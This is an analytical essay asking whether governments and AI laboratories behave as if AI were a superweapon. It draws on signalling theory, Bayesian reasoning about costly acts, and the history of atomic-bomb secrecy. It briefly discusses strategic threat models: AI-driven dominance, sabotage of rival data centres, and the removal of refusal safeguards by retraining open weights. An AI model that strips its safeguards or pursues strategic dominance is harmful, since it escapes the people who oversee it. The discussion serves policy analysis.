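# Do Governments and AI Laboratories Act as if AI Were a Superweapon?

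## What would it mean to act as if AI were a superweapon?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which once took human thought, such as writing, programming or finding flaws in software. Companies in the United States and China spend very large sums on it, and many American officials describe the spending as a race that one country will win. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026). *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) points out that the White House was calling AI "superintelligence" by the autumn of 2026. Researchers reserve that word for AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work, a step beyond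 artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans at most of it.

Talk of this kind implies that AI is, or will soon become, a superweapon, meaning a technology that gives its first holder a military advantage rivals cannot offset. Scientists and governments expected that of the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1945, and they hid, guarded and funded their work accordingly. Anyone who expects the same of AI has reason to do likewise, while someone who expects a valuable commercial technology has reason to publish, sell and give away their work. How people handle AI is therefore evidence of what they expect from it, and often better evidence than what they say, because acting usually requires giving something up.

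### Models and weights

A modern AI system is a *model*, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, which start out roughly random. In training, computers run the model on huge amounts of text and other data, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights contain what the model has learned.

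Training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models in existence, takes a great many specialised chips running for weeks or months, but copying it takes almost no resources. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further. Further training can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, which is why the policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Locked Down* (2026) that such safeguards will never satisfy governments when the weights are public.

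A *laboratory*, meaning a company that builds frontier models, can keep a model's weights on its own machines and sell access over the internet, which lets it monitor customers and cut them off. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, nobody can take them back. Most of the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. A state that wanted to deny AI to a rival would have to protect the weights and the chips, as well as the training methods, which spread through papers and through what employees know.

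### The superweapon expectation

The fullest recent statement of the superweapon idea is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). It distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example by using an AI-built cyberweapon to destroy a country's critical infrastructure suddenly and comprehensively. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance itself. AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence work, and a rival that could no longer strike back would have to accept terms. The paper compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors among the Aztecs.

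The comparison with a superweapon depends on whether a small lead in AI could grow into one that a rival cannot close. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace, and then ten thousand copies of it. Even if all that labour sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into one year. If one country started six months before the other, which is about the gap that 80,000 Hours put between the best American and Chinese models in 2026, it would make five years' worth of progress before its rival began. The rival would then face weapons and code-breaking tools years ahead of its own, and the leader might use them within those six months.

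If AI were a superweapon, it would make sense to keep research secret and deny technology to rivals. Each published method, stolen file, or chip sold to a rival would shorten the only lead that mattered, and the commercial losses from preventing this would be small by comparison.

A government that believed AI was a superweapon would not have to race to build it, though. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, has proposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be a mistake because so much is at stake that China, seeing the compound by satellite, would sabotage the training runs or attack the data centres rather than wait for the result. They expect a standoff in which every power can threaten the others' projects in this way, and they call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine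 of mutual assured destruction. So a government that expected a superweapon might also spy on rival data centres, prepare to disable them, or negotiate, and talks with Beijing do not show that Washington has stopped worrying.

### The general-purpose expectation

People on the other side usually compare AI to electricity. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this comparison. Factory owners could buy electric power from the 1880s on, but the gains hardly showed in the productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. Swapping a steam engine for an electric motor saved little. Even a country with the best dynamos therefore gained very little until owners rebuilt their factories around the production line, which meant changing the buildings,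 the organisation of work and the way they hired and trained.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They distinguish inventing methods, which can go very fast, from building products and from adoption, which depends on how quickly organisations change. One survey they cite found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. By "normal" they mean that the effects take decades and that existing institutions have time to respond, and they count even electricity and the internet as normal. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Their essay leaves out military AI, which limits how much it can settle about weapons.

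Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, contrasts two kinds of AI race in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). One is a sprint to AGI, which he thinks is how national security circles see the race. The other is a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to spread AI through their whole economies. He argues that general-purpose technologies raise productivity, and that a country that keeps growing can afford military strength. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), he cites the Soviet Union as a warning, because it was a leader in electrical innovation but by 1970 had lost to the United States in putting electricity to use. He would judge the contest by whether small firms in Qinghai or Iowa can use what the famous laboratories invent.

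Under this expectation, openness and sales are advantageous because published methods bring in talent and improvements from outside, and foreign customers who build on a country's chips and models come to depend on them. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* draws the same contrast between an arms race, in which secrecy and denial dominate, and a "platform race," whose outcome depends on whose products people adopt.

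The two camps have answered each other. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. The first, that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse, is probably the main disagreement. If AI can do the research and reorganise the work itself, diffusion would take less than the forty years it took to rebuild factories. The other disputed point is whether rivals can follow. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, grants that American laboratories might reach superintelligence but doubts that the advantage would be decisive, because Chinese laboratories would follow closely, much as the Soviet Union did with the bomb.

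Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, doubts the premise that AI is a superweapon. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI, meaning one system that exceeds human cognition in every area, at close to zero. He argues that machines can observe and act in war while judgement about goals and values stays with people, so the hard problems are organisational, such as commanders trusting automation too much or officers losing skills they still need. He also explains superweapon talk by the interests behind it. AI firms benefit from fear of AI because safety rules burden smaller competitors more, and defence contractors and procurement offices benefit from fear of a Chinese victory. If he is right, we should see a lot of superweapon language but little conduct to match it, except where the conduct also brings in money or budget.

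### Dangerous without being decisive

Much of what governments and laboratories did in 2026 fits neither picture well. The Harvard economist Jason Furman explains why in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026). He compares frontier models to cars whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour. The extra speed matters only to racing drivers, the equivalent of people in cybersecurity and certain cutting-edge research. He adds military espionage as a field where "the second best just may not work". For the wider economy, he expects adoption to matter much more than who reaches the frontier first.

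A model that finds unknown flaws in the software of banks and power grids can do great harm without deciding the balance of power. Its owner can break into systems that others cannot for some months, until defenders repair the flaws or somebody else builds an equally good model. 80,000 Hours describes Claude Mythos, built by the American laboratory Anthropic, as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects a Chinese equivalent within months.

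In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion does not protect against misuse. But they think denying attackers access would delay them by a few months at most, because the core techniques of AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They would use those months to repair hospitals, schools and power grids, and they do not object in principle to giving defenders early access to a new model.

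Leicht reads the same events as the start of a more permanent shift toward state control. He argues that modern states do not tolerate private control of dangerous technology and will tighten their grip with every incident, "slowly but inevitably". He describes an old motive, keeping a monopoly on violence, which a government can have without believing that AI will subdue China.

A government that considers AI dangerous but not a superweapon may still act much like one that expects a superweapon. In the 1990s the US government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, though nobody expected encryption to give its first holder dominance. The duration and breadth of restrictions distinguish the two cases better than their severity does. A government worried about AI as a hacking tool restricts particular models and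 can lift the restrictions once defenders have caught up. One that expects a superweapon has no such end point and must also restrict chips and methods. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, takes a similarly mixed position. It counts at least five races with China, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy.

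### The actors

The most important American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In China, both large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, build frontier models.

The White House sets US AI policy, mostly by executive order. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on AI and cybersecurity, gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence and code-breaking service, which defines the models the order covers. The Pentagon buys AI and decides which suppliers it trusts. The Commerce Department runs export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical data abroad. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Other departments get involved when AI threatens something they oversee. Leicht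 reports that small banks' worries about cyberattacks brought in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets the direction, the State Council and its ministries carry it out, and the People's Liberation Army is the military customer. Neither government holds a single view of AI, because an intelligence officer, a trade official and a Treasury secretary can expect different things from the same model.

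### Conduct that each expectation predicts

Some of these predictions come from the writers above. Narayanan and Kapoor list export controls, licences and bans on open weights as policies that make sense against superintelligence but do damage otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track chips and protect weights. The rest follow from what each kind of actor could lose.

Publication and security practices are the hardest to interpret, because any company hides methods that were expensive to develop from its competitors. Hiring is also hard to interpret. A large share of the best AI researchers are Chinese nationals, so a government that expected a superweapon would want them on the project but would also fear what knowledge they might take home. Conduct that costs a laboratory sales or a government tax revenue has fewer other explanations.

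| Conduct | If the actor expects a superweapon | If the actor expects a general-purpose technology | If the actor expects a dangerous but not decisive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Withholds any method that could help a rival state, even one with no commercial value | Publishes widely to attract talent and users; keeps back what competitors could sell | Publishes most methods; holds back details of attacks until defenders have repaired the flaws |
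| Security | Guards weights and methods against foreign intelligence services, even where this slows the work | Protects trade secrets and customer data as other software companies do | Guards the few dangerous models heavily, and relaxes once equally capable ones are common |
| Hiring | Vets staff, restricts foreign nationals or keeps them under watch, and makes it hard to leave for a rival | Hires internationally at market pay and favours easy immigration | Vets only the people who handle the dangerous models |
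| Classification | Makes frontier research secret from an early stage | Classifies military uses only | Classifies test results, danger thresholds and attack methods; leaves research open |
| Exports | Denies rivals chips, weights and technical help, whatever the lost sales | Sells as widely as possible so that foreign users come to depend on its products | Requires licences for particular models, often for a limited time; sells most chips |
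| Open release | Forbids or refuses it for capable models | Encourages it | Delays it until defenders have had time with the model |

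## When does an action show belief better than a statement?

A laboratory head who says that AI will decide the balance of power may well believe it, but would have reason to say it even without believing it, because the claim attracts investors, recruits and government contracts. Listeners who know this learn little from the statement about what the speaker believes. Economists and political scientists call such a statement *cheap talk*, meaning that the speaker loses nothing if it is false.

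*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes situations in which one player has information that another lacks, and the other tries to infer it from the first player's actions. Michael Spence gave the classic example in 1973. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. If able people find studying easier, they are more likely to get degrees, so employers can learn something about ability from a degree even if, as Spence assumed, studying does not make people more productive.

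A *costly signal*, like the degree, is an act that someone is unlikely to take without holding the belief or intention it conveys, because they would lose too much by it. The act need not hurt a sincere actor, since what matters is the net cost to someone who is pretending, as Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. For instance, a government that expects AI to be only a valuable product loses much more by refusing to sell chips to China than one that expects a superweapon.

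Yoder also explains why talk can mislead in either direction. States bargaining over something, such as a disputed territory, gain by exaggerating how much they care about it, while states that want to calm a rival gain by looking harmless. An official who wants money from Congress, or wants Beijing to feel outmatched, benefits from calling AI a superweapon. But a government that feared the sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues predict, or the preventive war that Patell and Guest (2026) discuss in *Demonstrating Restraint*, would do better to play down its AI. A government's public statements may therefore not show whether it expects a superweapon.

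Statements are sometimes informative. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* discusses a case from the 1870s, when Russia and Austria-Hungary seemed close to war. After diplomatic exchanges with Bismarck, the Russian government came to expect Germany to support Austria-Hungary, although Germany had made no sacrifice to prove that it would. Such a warning may always carry some risk, since the state that hears it may start looking for other allies. A company's statement to investors also carries risk, because shareholders can sue if it is false, while a speech at a conference carries much less.

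### What makes an act costly

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to back their threats and promises. They can *sink costs* by taking an expensive step up front, such as mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, any leader who sends either signal follows through when challenged, so nobody bluffs. He found it puzzling that this reasoning does not hold in every real case.

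Part of the answer may be that one act can have several effects. Mobilising troops costs money whether or not war comes, but it also makes victory more likely if war does come, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models both effects and finds that bluffing becomes possible again. An expensive act therefore makes a bluff less likely but does not rule it out.

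Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classifies costs by whether the actor incurs them now or later, and whether the amount depends on what the actor does afterwards. This gives four kinds of cost, two of which Fearon had already described. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

| Mechanism | When the actor pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
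|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A government builds facilities for testing AI models |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the actor pays only if it breaks its word | A developer publicly commits to testing its models |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | A state keeps accounts of how data centres use their AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the actor recovers some of the cost by following through | A developer invests in models whose workings people can interpret |

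A tied-hands signal works only if someone is willing to punish a broken promise. If a laboratory pledges to pause training under certain conditions, but neither customers nor regulators would mind if it went ahead, the pledge is close to cheap talk. Patell and Guest raise the same doubt about governments, suggesting that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

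Installment costs matter because many protective measures have to continue for years. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, for which he estimates an upkeep of about $260 million a year. After building the base, the government must keep paying for guards, maintenance and specialised staff, and it also accepts a continuing risk of accidents. Similarly, a laboratory pays once to install strong locks, but it has to keep choosing to screen its staff and slow down its own researchers. Because an actor can stop bearing installment costs, observers who see a programme start have to guess how long it will last.

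Reducible costs come closest to a bet. Quek gives the example of bomb shelters, which do little to win a battle but make a war less terrible for the side that has them. Shelters are worth the money only if there is a war, so a government that builds them seems to take war seriously. Protection against foreign spies is similar, because it is worth the money only if spies come and the loss would matter. Mobilising troops can show resolve, but spending of this kind also depends on what the actor thinks will happen.

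It is less certain that observers respond to costs as the theory says they should. Quek had 1,707 American adults read about an invented country that threatens war over territory, and set the cost of the threat at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, only a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0. For reducible costs, a cost of 2 also raised credibility. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that members of Israel's parliament also considered both sunk costs and tied hands when judging resolve.

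These are surveys about made-up crises. In an earlier bargaining experiment, Quek found that players assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way just as often without that signal. Sinking costs was therefore evidence of a player's resolve, which opponents failed to use.

### Signals and indices

In most of this work, costly signals are things that actors do in order to be believed. The political scientist Robert Jervis also considered what actors reveal when they are not trying to persuade anyone. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), he distinguished *signals*, which an actor sends to convey its intentions, from *indices*, which observers take as evidence because they are hard to fake. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, explains that indices are either too costly to fake or too closely tied to the actor's basic character.

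Many indices are unintentional, which is much of their value. Carl Spaatz, a former head of the US Air Force, thought civilian shelters would be among the best indicators of Soviet intentions. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. According to Quek, this was one of three key reports that reached Khrushchev right before he wrote to Kennedy to propose a settlement. Whether or not Washington wanted Moscow to find out, preparing the hospitals made sense only if officials thought people might soon need them.

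AI companies and governments also leave such traces when they advertise for counter-intelligence staff, apply for building permits, sign electricity contracts and write rules about which employees may enter which rooms. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that anything an AI company visibly does could be a signal, even if the company didn't intend it as one. But observers have to interpret these signals themselves. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who took Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A company had built it, but these writers treated private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

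An actor who learns which indices people watch can manage them. If journalists treat armed guards as proof that a laboratory has something dangerous, the laboratory can hire guards as advertising.

Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries' intentions, adds that organisations shape which indicators their members find credible, so political leaders and intelligence agencies can rely on different evidence about the same country. Likewise, people who already think AI is a superweapon will tend to notice security measures, and those who think the idea is hype will tend to notice sales. An analyst can partly correct for this bias by estimating how likely each act would be under each view before looking at who did what.

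### Beliefs and preferences

Even an honest, expensive and unintended act may not reveal a belief, because people act on beliefs and preferences together. A man carrying an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. An observer can infer the man's forecast from the umbrella only if they know how much he minds the rain. This *identification problem* affects nearly all evidence about what governments and laboratories expect from AI.

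Suppose a company can make its weights safe from foreign intelligence services for $1 billion a year. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that a theft is certain without this protection, and that it hurts the company only if AI turns out to be a superweapon. The company should buy the protection if

*p* × *L* > $1 billion,

where *p* is the probability that it gives to the superweapon and *L* is what it would lose in that case. If the directors care only about revenue and put *L* at $5 billion, the purchase shows that they think the probability is above 20%. If they care about their country's defeat and put *L* at $1 trillion, it shows only that they think it is above 0.1%. The two companies do exactly the same thing, though one takes the superweapon very seriously and the other may consider it a remote possibility.

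Hiring is even harder to interpret, because a company may behave the same way whether or not it expects AI to become a superweapon. An engineer who could cut a laboratory's $30 billion annual computing bill by 1% would save it $300 million a year, whether the computers were running office software or building a superweapon. A company that expected the superweapon might privately value the engineer at far more than that, but it only has to beat the next-best offer. The salary therefore reflects what a rival was willing to pay at least as much as what the company expects.

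Government actions are also hard to interpret because one policy can serve several aims. Yoder notes that a state watching a rival often cannot tell which issue motivated an act, and so cannot tell what the act implies for the issues it cares about most. A ban on selling chips to China might come from fear of a superweapon, concern about ordinary military uses such as targeting, or a wish to have something to trade away in tariff negotiations.

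One way to infer beliefs from actions is to look at actors whose preferences we know fairly well, such as companies, which want profit. Another is to follow one actor over time. If a laboratory wanted the same things in March as in February but doubled its guards after testing a new model, its beliefs probably changed. This second method is less reliable for governments. Patell and Guest point out that a state's aims can shift when its officials are replaced or change their minds, whereas most signalling models assume fixed aims.

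### How far an act should move the odds

Since few acts settle the matter, it helps to calculate how far each one should move an observer's opinion. The calculation uses odds. If an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory expects a superweapon and an 80% chance that it expects a valuable commercial technology, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. After seeing an act, the observer should update as follows:

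posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an act if the laboratory expects a superweapon, divided by the probability of the same act if it expects a commercial technology. The ratio quantifies Yoder's condition that an act is informative to the extent that sincere actors are more likely than others to do it.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory would make a record pay offer with probability 0.9 if it expected a superweapon and 0.8 if it expected a commercial technology. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. If an observer starts with a 20% probability that the laboratory expects a superweapon, the offer raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.28 and the probability to 22%. The offer is weak evidence despite its size, because a laboratory would probably make it whichever it expected.

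Suppose the probability of building security strong enough to keep out a hostile state is 0.5 for a laboratory that expects a superweapon and 0.05 for a commercially minded one. The likelihood ratio is 10, so seeing such security raises the odds that a laboratory expects a superweapon from 0.25 to 2.5, and the probability from 20% to 71%. It matters little that half of the laboratories expecting a superweapon would not build such security, because the result depends mainly on how rarely a commercially minded laboratory would. If one in four would do so, say because large customers insisted, the ratio would drop to 2 and the probability would reach only 33%. Most disagreements about what an act means are about how likely it would be without the belief, and people who argue about AI seldom state that probability.

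The absence of an action is also evidence. With the same figures, the absence of a record offer has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, which lowers the probability from 20% to 11%. An observer would therefore learn much more from the absence of a record offer than from its presence. The absence of state-proof security has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers the probability from 20% to roughly 12%.

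The result also depends on which alternatives are compared. The next table, again with invented numbers, adds the expectation that AI is a dangerous but not decisive tool. Each weight is the starting probability times the probability of strong security under that expectation, and each new probability is the weight divided by the sum of all three weights (0.215).

| What the laboratory expects | Probability before | Probability of state-proof security | Weight | Probability after |
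|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superweapon | 20% | 0.5 | 0.100 | 46.5% |
| A valuable commercial technology | 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 11.6% |
| A dangerous but not decisive tool | 30% | 0.3 | 0.090 | 41.9% |

Strong security now counts heavily against the idea that governments and laboratories see AI as a purely commercial product, but it hardly shows whether they see it as a superweapon or as a dangerous tool. To tell which, an observer would have to see how long the security lasts.

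### Two acts with one cause

An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several acts only if the acts are independent of each other given what the actor expects. Otherwise, multiplying them can make a weak case look overwhelming.

Suppose that the laboratory with strong security also starts vetting its foreign staff, and that this act alone would also have a likelihood ratio of 10. If the laboratory did both things because it had signed a defence contract that required them, the second act adds no evidence. Under the contract, the laboratory will vet its staff with a probability of perhaps 0.95 whatever it expects from AI, so the second act's likelihood ratio, given the first, is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1. The combined ratio is 10 × 1 = 10, and the observer should stay at 71%. Multiplying 10 by 10 would wrongly raise the odds from 0.25 to 25 and make the observer 96% sure that the laboratory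 expects a superweapon.

The evidence from the two acts usually overlaps only in part. If a laboratory that has already built strong security would vet its staff with probability 0.9 if it expected a superweapon and 0.6 if it did not, vetting multiplies the odds that it expects one by 1.5, and the probability rises to 79%. In general, the weight of the second act depends on how much more likely the belief makes it, *given that the first has happened*.

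It is easy to mistake several government actions with a common cause for independent evidence. If five agencies restrict the same model because the White House told them to, an observer has only one decision to interpret. A single alarming incident can likewise prompt several companies to act at once. The problem is especially severe with speeches, because officials repeat phrases from shared briefings.

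### Four tests

Nobody has measured the probabilities that the rule requires, so in practice an observer has to judge them roughly. Four questions help.

An act is evidence about the beliefs of the people who bear its cost. An official who blocks an export imposes the loss on a company and may gain politically, and an executive who buys security spends shareholders' money. The cost also has to be large for whoever bears it. CSET notes that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Patell and Guest add that if AI brings enormous growth, sums that look large today may come to seem trivial, so an actor who expects that growth may spend billions readily.

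An action is better evidence of belief when the actor cannot reverse it. A government can withdraw a licence requirement within weeks, so it may impose one on a fairly mild suspicion. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, and anyone who does it while expecting a superweapon gives the weapon to every rival. Willingly releasing a very capable model is therefore strong evidence that the publisher does not expect a superweapon. Irreversible restrictions are rarer, and an actor that accepts one has probably thought about it harder.

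An action is better evidence of belief when the actor did not mean others to see it. Conduct revealed by a leak, a lawsuit or a building permit is less likely to be staged than conduct announced in a press release. But governments that expect a superweapon have reason to hide what they are doing, and a well-hidden programme looks from outside much like no programme. The absence of visible secrecy is therefore weaker evidence against such a belief than the absence of something nobody could hide, such as a ban on sales.

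An act is weak evidence of belief if another motive would have produced it anyway. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, however dramatic the act looks. For companies, the usual other motives are profit, reputation and fear of lawsuits. For officials, they are budgets, elections and rivalry between departments. The best evidence comes from acts that the other motive would have discouraged. For example, profit does not easily explain why a company would refuse to sell a model that customers want and competitors already offer, although fear of being sued might.

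## How did governments act when they did expect a superweapon?

Historians have the letters, minutes and memoirs of the people who worked on uranium between 1939 and 1945, so they know fairly well who expected an atomic bomb and when. They can check how closely people's actions matched their beliefs, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists named fission. If each fission freed two or more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction and release an enormous amount of energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard had patented the idea and persuaded the British government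 to keep the patent secret, warning that it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. They had much the same evidence but disagreed about how to act on a small chance of disaster.

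On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, that he might soon cable to propose keeping results secret. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. A few days later, after a long argument, Fermi accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

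Szilard and his friends then proposed a scheme to laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and thought military experts would learn of any important result anyway. Edward Teller, one of Szilard's allies, remembered Bohr insisting that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics". The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner quotes this recollection in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on AI and national security. Even so, Bohr drafted a letter asking his own institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results. An observer could easily have mistaken his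 cooperation for a sign that he expected a bomb.

Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. He also feared that if others published first, his team would struggle to get money for industrial nuclear power, which he expected well before any bomb. An American news service had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that scientists in Washington had already observed the crucial neutrons.

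On 7 April Joliot cabled that he wanted to publish at once. His team's next paper, published on 22 April, put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany who read it alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research. Publishing was consistent with Joliot's belief that a bomb was remote, but a physicist who expected a bomb might also have published if he thought silence was futile.

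### The physicists censor themselves

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and on anything else remotely useful to the military. American journals kept publishing much as before. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper calculating that a nuclear reactor would probably work. When he asked the US government's uranium committee for help with secrecy that April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

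Two results withheld that spring show why secrecy mattered. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Graphite, a form of carbon, could therefore serve as a reactor's *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb.

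In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection, published the first step of the process that Turner had described. Protests came from as far away as Britain, and they helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a review system under the National Research Council. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, he passed them round a small committee, and he told the editors whether to print them. He said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. The physicist Henry Smyth stressed in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the government's official account of the bomb, that the arrangement was voluntary. It was working about a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

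Withholding results hurt the careers of physicists who had not yet made a name, and Szilard had suggested that the government top up young researchers' salaries to compensate them. Because the physicists accepted this setback, their silence is good evidence of what they believed. It is weak evidence about the government, which had provided just $6,000 by then.

### Thirty-three months of delay

The US government had heard about the possibility early. In March 1939 Pegram arranged for Fermi to meet Navy officials, who asked to be kept informed. That autumn President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein and appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The committee's first report, dated 1 November, mentioned an atomic bomb as a possibility.

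The government then provided very little money. According to Smyth, the Army and Navy transferred the $6,000 in February 1940, and the first contract under the new National Defense Research Committee, worth $40,000, took effect that November. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects totaling about $300,000. By then the committee had approved several million dollars for the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar.

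Officials did this because radar would clearly help in the war, while most physicists who considered an atomic bomb thought it would need tons of uranium. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that kilograms would be enough if the uranium was mostly the rare isotope uranium-235. The British government set up the MAUD committee to check their result. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb would need 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and perhaps two or three years of work, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Churchill then decided to go ahead with the project.

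Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American military research, took the British conclusions to Roosevelt that October. The president agreed to a broader programme, and they limited discussions of policy to six people. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had not seen the British report, reached a similar though more cautious conclusion in November. Bush enlarged and reorganised the work in December 1941, 33 months after Fermi's meeting with the Navy. Roosevelt had known for two years that a bomb might be possible, but he had now learned that it might be ready before the war ended.

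### The crash programme

The bomb programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The original estimate was about $148 million. In its most expensive year, the project took 1.0% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product. The Congressional Research Service dates that peak to 1946, but monthly figures from the official history show spending of $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946. A reader posted those monthly figures below Wellerstein's article *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

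The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. People kept leaving and being replaced, so the total number who worked on the bomb was higher. Wellerstein estimates that it reached about half a million, or one American in 250, before the war ended.

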